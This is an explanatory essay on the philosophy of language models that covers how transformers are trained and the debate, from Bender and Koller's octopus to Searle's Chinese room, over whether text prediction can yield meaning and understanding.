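# Whether autoregressive language models can understand, refer and intend to communicate

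## How the models are built and what is in question

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one small unit at a time, each depending on the ones before it. ChatGPT, Gemini and most other chatbots run on such models. People tend to read a chatbot's output as they read other text, assuming that the sentences mean something, that the names in them refer to real people and places, and that the writer meant to communicate something. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how much of this is literally true of chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires intentions of a kind the models lack. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the sentences can be meaningful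 even if nothing inside the model counts as a mental state. A fair amount of the dispute depends on how the models work, which published arguments sometimes get wrong.

### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as numbers, not as letters or words. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with an identifying number. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the tokeniser starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the resulting vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The cuts depend on how often sequences occur, not on what they mean. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, and GPT-3's keeps 940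 whole but splits 941 into 9 and 41.

The first and much the largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers take a huge collection of text and have the network predict, at every position, which token comes next. The mathematics is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor has the form P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. This factorization holds for any sequence, however it was produced, so predicting from left to right does not by itself restrict which texts a model can assign high probability to.

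A network might split "The bat flew" into three tokens and give "The" a probability of 0.2 as an opening, "bat" 0.05 after "The", and "flew" 0.5 after "The bat". The whole sentence then has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities. Here the loss is 1.61 + 3.00 + 0.69, or about 5.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). More than half of it comes from "bat", the least expected word. If an adjustment doubled the probability of "bat" to 0.1 and left the other two unchanged, the loss would drop to about 4.6.

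During pretraining, the model only assigns probabilities to text that already exists; it does not pick words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines the loss as the gap between the whole predicted distribution and the token that actually comes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye instead say that the model samples an output and then receives the right answer, and Barolo says that the loss compares a sampled token with the correct one. Both descriptions are mistaken, which matters a little because they make pretraining sound like practice in speaking. Tokens are selected only when someone uses the model to generate text. The model computes a distribution, a sampling routine selects one token, the program appends that token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

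### Masks, gaps and the two-part design

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Their central operation is attention, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions and gives more weight to the relevant ones. During training, the network receives the whole sentence at once and computes all its predictions in parallel, so a position could copy the word it is supposed to predict from the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to predict "apple" after "The boy ate the" and must have no access to "apple" while it does so.

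The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). Attention begins with a relevance score for every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns these scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one. The mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, so softmax gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. In "The bat flew", the position of "bat" can draw on "The" and "bat" but not on "flew", while the position of "flew" can draw on all three words.

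An encoder, such as Google's BERT, has no causal mask. Every position has access to the whole sentence, which makes next-token prediction pointless as a training task, so developers use masked language modelling, in which they hide some tokens and train the network to restore them. If the middle word of the same sentence is hidden, the input becomes "The ___ flew", and the network has to recover "bat" from the words on both sides. If it gives "bat" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 nats, and the two visible words contribute nothing. When a text has several gaps, their losses are added together, but the network predicts each hidden word independently. Xiao and Zhu's example hides "early" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm", and the network predicts each word without using its prediction for the other, though the proverb ties them together.

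Xiao and Zhu treat next-token prediction as a special case of masked language modelling in which everything to the right of the predicted token is hidden. So an argument that guessing missing words could never produce understanding applies to BERT as well as to GPT.

The original transformer had two parts, which Türkoğlu (2026) summarizes in *Large Language Models* as an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. The encoder turns the input into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. The decoder generates one token at a time under a causal mask. It also uses cross-attention, which lets each of its positions gather information from the encoder's vectors. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the training with a sentence about puppies. The encoder receives "The puppies are frolicking" and the decoder learns to continue with "outside the house". When the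 decoder predicts "house", ordinary attention supplies information from "outside the", and cross-attention supplies information from the encoder's vectors for all four input words. The decoder estimates P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the input and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the output so far. An encoder-decoder model that generates text this way is therefore autoregressive too.

A decoder-only model has no encoder or cross-attention. The user's question and the model's reply form one continuous sequence, and the same layers process both.

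The large majority of today's chatbots are decoder-only models. Companies disclose little about how their closed models are built, but Barolo classes GPT-4 and Gemini as decoder-only, along with the open DeepSeek R1, and the 2026 survey of language models across industries finds that most releases with downloadable weights are too. The basic design has also been stable. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, released in 2019. This doesn't show that a separate encoder is useless, because the field switched designs without a rigorous comparison, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*.

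Two recent models from Google DeepMind show that a decoder-only model need not be limited to text and that a chatbot need not write one token at a time, though such models remain exceptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model page, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 feeds image patches and raw audio straight into a single decoder-only transformer. This matters for any argument that assumes the models have never had anything but text. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* page describes an encoder-decoder design with bidirectional attention that generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel.

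### How "bat" gets its context

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base much of their case on the ambiguity of the word "bat", which can name a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. They claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector for both senses, so no internal state involving that vector could determine whether the output is about the animal or the equipment.

A transformer language model first looks up each token in a table and retrieves one fixed vector for it (most designs also supply information about the token's position). Older systems such as Word2Vec stopped at the fixed vector, but a transformer updates it at each layer. To do this, the network computes three more vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at another, the higher the attention score, and the more of the second position's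 value the first takes in. The network then adds the result to the first position's current vector.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first tracking animals and the second tracking sport, and "bat" started at (1, 1). In "The cave was home to a bat", let the position of "bat" give half its attention to "cave", whose value is (2, 0), and the other half to words whose values are zero. The layer adds (1, 0), and "bat" moves to (2, 1). In "The umpire inspected the bat", half the attention goes to "umpire", whose value is (0, 2), and "bat" moves to (1, 2). Real vectors are far longer, and nobody labels the numbers. According to Xiao and Zhu, GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers per vector and repeats the process over 96 layers. Barolo describes the same divergence for "bank", whose vector starts out the same in both contexts but ends up very different after "river" or "money" influences it.

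The argument from the shared vector fails as stated because the output depends on the later vectors, which do differ. The causal mask stops a decoder from using later words, and in "The bat flew" nothing useful comes before "bat", so the decoder has to combine "bat" with "flew" at the position of "flew". Even then, "flew" does not settle the meaning, since a baseball bat can fly out of someone's hands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are still right that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways, and that a difference between two vectors does not by itself make them about different things.

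### What post-training adds

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token prediction loss as in pretraining.

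Reinforcement learning changes the training objective as well as the text. In the version that uses human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the second network scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Türkoğlu reports that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest models in that study, the extra training took under 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's pretraining. Other developers replace human judgement with automatic checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from rules that checked whether its final answers were correct and properly formatted, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics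 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that the models are trained "from start to finish" to predict tokens. That is accurate for supervised fine-tuning but not for reinforcement learning, where the model samples a whole answer during training and receives a score for it. There is no correct next token to compare with. The premise that training only ever rewarded prediction is therefore out of date for current chatbots, though whether such training gives a model anything like an aim is a much harder question.

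### Three questions and two kinds of meaning

The question of whether a chatbot "really means" what it writes combines several questions. One is roughly whether the model understands what sentences mean. Another is about reference, the relation between an expression, or a speaker using it, and the thing it is about. A third is whether the model has communicative intentions. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a communicative intention is an intention to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

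Understanding, referring and intending to communicate can occur separately. In the automatic station announcement "The 9.15 to Leeds is late", "Leeds" refers to the city, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker understands the sentence or intends to inform anyone. Someone who silently follows a conversation understands it without communicating anything. We can reasonably attribute the intention behind the announcement to the railway's staff. This is harder with a chatbot, because no member of staff composed the particular sentence it produces.

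Sentence meaning is what a sentence means in its context by the conventions of its language, while speaker meaning is what a speaker means by uttering it on a particular occasion. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may mean that the host should close the window, though the sentence itself is about temperature. A model's output could have sentence meaning even if the model meant nothing by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the two are so clearly separate. They distinguish an expression's standing meaning, which convention fixes independently of any occasion, from what a speaker literally says on a given occasion. The standing meaning of "A bat is stuck in the window" allows for either the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose a speaker, Sita, mistakes a piece of sports equipment in the window for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone around her can tell what it is, so they take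 her to be talking about equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she did not say something true, and infer that her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though everyone else found the other interpretation natural. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, arguing that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and that a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions among many.

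If they are right, then if models have no intentions, their sentences have no meaning. But that inference needs an argument, and the verdict on Sita is their own estimate of what people would think. Grindrod, who rejects the inference from missing mental states to meaningless words, can agree that a model intends nothing and still hold that its sentences have their usual English meanings.

### Where the arguments start

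Sceptical arguments also start from different facts about the model, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye use three different starting points within a few pages. The differences matter because the starting points apply to different systems and fail in different ways.

Some argue that because the models were trained to predict tokens, any beliefs they have must be about correlations between tokens. Millière and Buckner warn that such arguments risk what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks a capacity because its operation can be described in simpler terms, such as next-token prediction. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Millière and Buckner allow that such arguments could work, but the critic must also give evidence that a system fitting the simpler description cannot have the capacity. The training objective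 alone is not such evidence, because it specifies what training rewarded but leaves open what the network learned to compute to obtain that reward.

Other arguments start from the network's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that tokenisation discards information about which units carry meaning, and that a transformer performs the same operations on amino acids as on English, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Their illustration of the first objection, in which the model breaks "How" into three letters, overstates the problem, since Barolo estimates that only 30 to 40% of a typical vocabulary consists of word parts and the rest is whole words. The amino acid comparison shows that an untrained transformer is not specific to any subject, but not what a network has learned after trillions of tokens of English. Millière and Buckner think experiments on the insides of trained models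 have to settle questions like that. Both objections, if sound, would also count against encoders, whereas an objection to the causal mask would not.

The remaining arguments start from sampling. Developers usually have the program draw the next token at random from the model's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is: the program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that" a model might give "participants" 8% and "women" 6%, a ratio of 1.33. A temperature of 0.5 raises the ratio to 1.78, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 1.15. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with a person, who chooses among different wordings of one thought. They argue that the tokens a model draws from share no such thought, and that an early draw constrains all the later ones, so the same question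 can get contradictory answers on different occasions.

At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the choice is no longer random, but the weights, vectors and predicted probabilities don't change. An argument based on random sampling therefore concerns a way of running the model, which a user can often change with one setting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the output is meaningless at every temperature, so they need their other arguments to support that claim.

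## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The best-known argument that predicting text could never teach a model what the text means comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Their argument applies to more than chatbots. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, whether it processes characters, words or whole sentences, and whether or not it processes them in sequence. This definition includes both BERT and GPT-2.

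### Two relations between words and the world

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting the listener to open a certain window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent always concerns something outside language, though this can be a bank account or an imaginary world.

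A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, which stays constant in every context of use. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of what standing meanings are. They require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects expressions to something outside language.

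In conversation, M depends on C. The speaker has an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener can tell from the standing meaning that the phrase refers to the emperor, but she needs the situation to work out that the photographer wants her to tuck a hand inside her coat.

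Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A language model's training data contains only form.
2. M and C both relate form to something other than form.
3. Data that contains only one side of a relation carries too little signal for anyone to learn the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn M or C.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Bender and Koller support it mainly with thought experiments.

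### The octopus and the Java code

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, since any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write on similar occasions, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

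The catapult exchange is meant to show that the listener supplies the meaning. A finds the reply meaningful because English sentences normally come from people who mean something by them, so her reaction is poor evidence that the sender meant anything. The bear example is intended to show that a demanding enough conversation would expose any system trained only on form. When Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

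Language models can now give the advice about bears that the octopus could not. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who has written several replies to Bender and Koller, reported in 2023 that existing models had given him decent advice on both catapults and bears, and today's chatbots do so easily. But unlike the octopus, chatbots are also trained on human ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on more than form from their argument, and they mention dialogues annotated for success as one source of the missing signal. The ratings look a lot like such annotations. The good advice therefore shows that prediction and post-training together can pass this test, but not how much prediction contributes.

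The story also gives the octopus very little to read. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, suggest connecting it to the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years instead, which would give it plenty of text about bears. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But this follows only if memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. A learner that has picked up general rules for composing answers doesn't need an infinite list, and Bender and Koller already allow the octopus to generalise across words that occur in similar contexts.

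Their Java example is cleaner because the meaning of a Java program is simply a function from inputs to outputs, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind or a listener's generosity. Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. In a companion example, the model is trained on a mass of English text and a mass of photographs with nothing to connect them, and is then asked how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. Bender and Koller readily call both tests ridiculous, since it is unfair to ask a model for something its training data left out. They want the reader to notice that omission.

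### Stochastic parrots

The argument's most quoted phrase, "stochastic parrot", came a year later. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The paper is mainly about the risks of large models, such as the biases they absorb from the web, and the parrot passage explains why readers mistake the output for meaningful communication. People interpret a text by forming a partial picture of the writer and of what they share with the writer. They do this even when there is no writer, in which case the coherence they find comes from them.

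"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes a stronger claim about the model itself than "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). It argues that no communicative intent lies behind generated text, and that the text doesn't draw on a picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. It adds that this could not be otherwise, because nothing in the training data involved sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason best supports the claim about communicative intent. It does not settle whether a network has built some model of the world from its training text, which depends on what is inside the trained network.

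Bender and Koller also appeal to experiments in which language models exploited accidental cues in comprehension tests. In one, BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments until researchers added negated copies of the examples, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. Its score then fell to chance. This is good evidence that BERT had not understood those arguments, but much weaker evidence about what a learner could get from text in principle, since a model can fail to learn something its data contains.

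Bender has kept to this position. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) prefers the term "corpus model" and accepts that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but finds "nothing like understanding" in a model of how word forms are distributed. In a later blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, she answers misreadings of the phrase and describes it as an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesise text. She denies ever saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot".

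### Does form carry traces of meaning?

Data with only one side of a relation can still carry information about the other side. Bender and Koller partly grant this. They describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, and they accept that the octopus learns some reflection of those intents. But people can sometimes reconstruct a thing from its projections. Many shadows cast from different angles may determine an object's shape even when one shadow does not. Sahlgren and Carlsson similarly argue that if meanings affect what people write, a learner can observe those effects in the writing. Step 3 therefore needs an argument that the effects are too faint or too ambiguous to learn from, and neither the octopus nor the Java case provides one. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, also think scepticism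 may be premature. They don't find it at all obvious that models of this kind could come to understand language, but they know of no definitive reason why they could not.

Bender and Koller cite evidence from children. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio, and toddlers learn names for things best when an adult is attending to the same object. These findings show how children learn, but they would show that machines must learn the same way only if there were no other way to learn meaning, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

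In the Java case, the training text already contains some information about what the code does. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code behaves properly, with lines such as "assert square(3) == 9". They mostly write tests they expect to pass, so these lines give examples of inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests, which they count as partial grounding. That equipment may not be necessary, because a model that can work out the square of 3 will give "9" a higher probability after the equals signs than a model that cannot, so ordinary next-token prediction already rewards the calculation.

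### When assertions are enough

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies mathematically how much a learner could get from assertions alone. The learner has access to an oracle, which is more useful than a set of unit tests because it reports whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text. The learner can make any finite number of queries. It emulates the language if it can turn every expression into a representation that lets a second program, with no access to the oracle, always tell from two representations and their context whether the expressions have the same value.

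Emulation is possible when the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first match. If shorter strings come first, it stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4". It represents each expression by the match's position in the list, so expressions with equal values get the same representation, even though the learner is never told what a number is.

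The proof fails when values depend on context, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-like languages that differ only in the value of a constant M, which may be any natural number or infinity. Programs in these languages test whether some number n is less than M. The learner has to decide when that test has the same value as the expression "True".

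Suppose M is infinite. Then the oracle answers "same" every time. The learner must eventually stop asking, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But the test fails at n = 1,001 in that language and never fails in the infinite one, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument applies with a larger finite M.

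Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, and they sketch an English version in which the secret number appears in the sentences "There is a number. n is less than it." The proof is sound, but it sets a severe standard, since the learner may never make an error, however large n is. Merrill and colleagues note that the definition does not allow for the slips a competent speaker makes. They also point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, that takes about 20 questions. It is also doubtful that the learner fails for lack of grounding, because someone allowed to run the programs would learn from each run only whether one particular n was below M, and would face the same difficulty.

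An appendix to the proof may matter more for real text, because a web corpus has many authors with conflicting beliefs. If the oracle returns "same" whenever at least one author would treat two expressions as equal, then even infinitely many queries are not enough to determine which expressions are equivalent. Merrill and colleagues do not prove anything about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder than code.

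### Reading entailment off probabilities

The following year, Merrill and different co-authors reached a much more hopeful result about a different relation, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, given certain assumptions about how people write, the probabilities of texts determine exactly which sentences entail which. A model that had learned those probabilities perfectly would therefore contain this information.

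Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Write P(x, y) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

P(x, y) = P(x, x)

Under the test, x entails y if a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. For example, let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". Suppose a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. At each turn, a speaker either says a sentence they believe or stops, with every option equally likely. Only speakers who believe he has two cats can say x. They have three options each turn (x, y or stopping), so they say x and then y with probability 1/9, and x twice with probability 1/9. Over all speakers, both probabilities are 1/27, so the test gives the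 correct result that x entails y.

In the other direction, P(y, x) is again 1/27. But speakers who believe there is one cat can also say y twice, which they do with probability 1/4 because they have two options each time. This raises P(y, y) to 13/108, or about 0.12, compared with about 0.04 for P(y, x), so y does not entail x.

Real people don't talk like this. They try to be informative and brief, as Grice observed, and having said "I have two cats" they seldom add "I have a cat". For speakers who weigh information against effort, Merrill and colleagues derive a second test, in which P(x, end) is the probability that a text consists of x and nothing more:

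P(x, y) / P(x, end) = P(y, y) / P(y, end)

Roughly, x entails y when saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. Suppose that "I have a cat" follows "I have two cats" one hundredth as often as the text ends there, and follows itself one hundredth as often as the text ends after it. The two ratios match, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". If "One is orange" follows "I have two cats" a fifth as often as the text ends there, but follows itself only one hundredth as often as the text ends after it, the ratios differ by a factor of 20, and there is no entailment. The ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x, a caveat added in an erratum.

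This directly answers step 3, because entailment depends on truth in possible situations, yet it can be recovered from data that contains no situations. The proof requires perfect probabilities, which counting sentences in a corpus won't supply. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the counting method needs about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to handle four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to handle ten-word sentences. A neural model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test relies on the probability of someone saying the same thing twice in a row. People do this so rarely that ordinary training does little to make the model's estimate accurate. In a toy language with three possible situations and a handful of utterances, a simple statistical model did separate entailed pairs from others better than chance. Merrill and colleagues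 doubted that the large models of 2022 would manage this with English.

### What happened with real models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right side of the equation from the logarithm of the left, which should give a value near zero for entailment and a higher one otherwise. On the general collections, the scores distinguished the two groups well above chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs scoring higher. This reversal was stronger in models that were better at predicting text, and in one model tracked during training, it emerged sharply after about a billion tokens. For sentences whose entailments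 depended on "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better.

The proposed explanation is that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. In samples of real writing, the share of sentences that followed from the five sentences before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in news, while the theory predicts at most about 0.001%. About 44% of these were plain repetitions, such as the Yelp reviewer who complained of a lemon in his beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. The theory still didn't account for the reversal when it allowed for speakers who repeat things in case the listener missed them. It might if it allowed for explanations that end in their own conclusion, but that account doesn't yet predict why "and" and "or" behave differently.

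This supports the claim that training on form teaches a model something about how meanings are related. It doesn't vindicate the 2022 theorem, whose assumptions about speakers turned out to be wrong in the respect that mattered. Part of the effect could also arise simply because an entailed sentence tends to share its topic and many of its words with the sentence before it, which could lead a model to assign it a high probability. Merrill and colleagues checked that sentence length alone did not explain the effect, but that check does not rule out shared vocabulary as a cause.

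Even if a model identified every entailment correctly, Bender and Koller could reply that it hadn't learned meaning. Knowing that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" does not tell anyone what a cat is. If "cat" and "dog" were exchanged in every text, along with everything people say about each, the pattern of entailments would be the same. Philosophers who think that a word's meaning is its role in inference may not see this as a problem, but Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between language and something outside it.

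### Matching word vectors to the world

Søgaard thinks that text can supply even this link. People everywhere talk about roughly the same world, so the statistics of how they use words should reflect its structure. A language model turns those statistics into a geometry, in which "violet" lies close to "purple" and far from "yellow". If the geometry is lopsided enough, it will fit the real colours in only one way, so no one needs to say which word goes with which colour.

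He imagines a radio that has listened to talk shows for years and carries a one-pixel camera. It has learned how the colour words are arranged from the talk, and how the colours are arranged from the camera. It can then match the two arrangements, as one might align two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. This would fail if the colour words were evenly spaced on a sphere, because many alignments would fit equally well. Researchers have already aligned the word vectors of two languages in a similar way, without a dictionary, and often matched words with more than 85% precision. Bender and Koller knew of such translation systems, and concluded that if they became really accurate, then accurate translation does not require understanding.

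In his own experiment, Søgaard used matching words and pictures to fit a linear map from the image vectors of ResNet152, an image classifier, to the word vectors of BERT. He then tested the map on pictures he had held back. The right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates, in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.13% for guessing. Larger language models did better.

That is a striking degree of similarity between two systems trained so differently, but it does not yet show grounding from text alone. Søgaard fitted the map using word-picture pairs, which are the kind of connection that Bender and Koller said was missing. ResNet152 had also learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so human labels had already shaped its geometry. Fitting the map without any pairs, and with an image model that had never seen a label, would refute the case of the jumping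 dogs outright. It would be less decisive for a model with no camera, because an outsider could construct the map but the model could not.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, object to an earlier version of Søgaard's argument at a more basic level. They argue that words are related as they are because people used them intentionally to talk about reality. Writing the sentences down cuts that connection and leaves only a trace of the intentions in the syntax, which a human reader can revive but a machine cannot. They say that calling this trace "inferential semantics" is like defining flying as moving through the air and then jumping up and down. They have a point about Søgaard's radio, which he describes as *wanting* to learn what colour words mean, a motive nobody has explained. But they do admit that the trace exists, and classifying it as syntax doesn't settle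 how much a learner can recover from it, which is the question the theorems and experiments address.

### One kind of understanding or several

Sahlgren and Carlsson think the whole dispute rests on what they call the singleton fallacy, the assumption that "understanding" names a single thing. Suppose a man carrying a heavy load looks at someone and calls out "door!" A bystander who replies "yes, it is" knows the word and what it refers to but misses the request. Another, who takes the load instead of opening the door, misreads the request but still helps. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish structural understanding, which is enough for using a word coherently in text, from the ability to pick out what it refers to, grasp what someone wants by saying it, and carry out what it describes. They argue that text is enough for structural understanding, and they see no theoretical reason to deny that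 this is real understanding.

They also think Bender and Koller's definition gives odd results. If understanding means recovering intents, then a scripted program that books restaurant tables by sorting each reply into one of a few preset intents understands language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension scores. Bender and Koller could weaken this objection by saying that the booking program recovers only a few intents from a few expressions, and so understands very little. A better objection is that intents are hard to identify. It is unclear whether they attach to words, sentences or whole novels, and speakers and audiences often disagree about what someone meant.

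The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that no model trained only on text could recognise a bear or perform a backflip. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that syntax captures something about it. But they refuse to call what BERT has learned meaning, because they regard conveying communicative intents as a core function of language, and a definition limited to relations between words leaves that out.

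## What understanding is, and whether predicting text can produce it

Sahlgren and Carlsson think "understanding" covers several different things. If so, anyone who says that language models lack it has to say which one they mean. Five accounts of understanding recur in the debate.

The least demanding account treats understanding as a reliable ability to respond sensibly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) formulates this as a definition of conversational intelligence, which is a disposition to give sensible replies to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The last clause excludes a system that can handle only the remarks people happen to have tried on it. Block then replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because a person who is paralysed, or who doesn't want to seem clever, can understand every word and say nothing. After improving the definition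 to avoid the usual objections, he raises a new one against it.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) adopts two more accounts, which go back to the philosopher Diego Marconi. Inferential competence is knowing what follows from what, for example that someone who buys a car has bought a vehicle. Referential competence is the ability to match words to things, such as finding the car in a car park. People can have one without much of the other. Someone who reads a lot about wading birds may know a great deal about the dunlin but fail to recognise one on a beach.

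On a fourth account, understanding a text means building a model of the situation it describes. Someone following a story, for example, keeps track of who is where and what has happened, including much that the text leaves out. The most demanding account requires a conscious experience of words making sense, which we don't have when we hear a language we don't know.

### The Chinese room and the giant table

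In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) wrote about programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program answers no, although that isn't in the story. It infers this from a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

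Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English that tells him which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. People outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. He means that it has no understanding at all, not a partial understanding like his own of German.

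Defenders of machine understanding reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that nothing inside him does. Searle replies that any Chinese subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That fairly describes what the man knows, but it is less clearly true of the memorised program, which can answer, given a story about a burned hamburger, that the customer didn't eat it.

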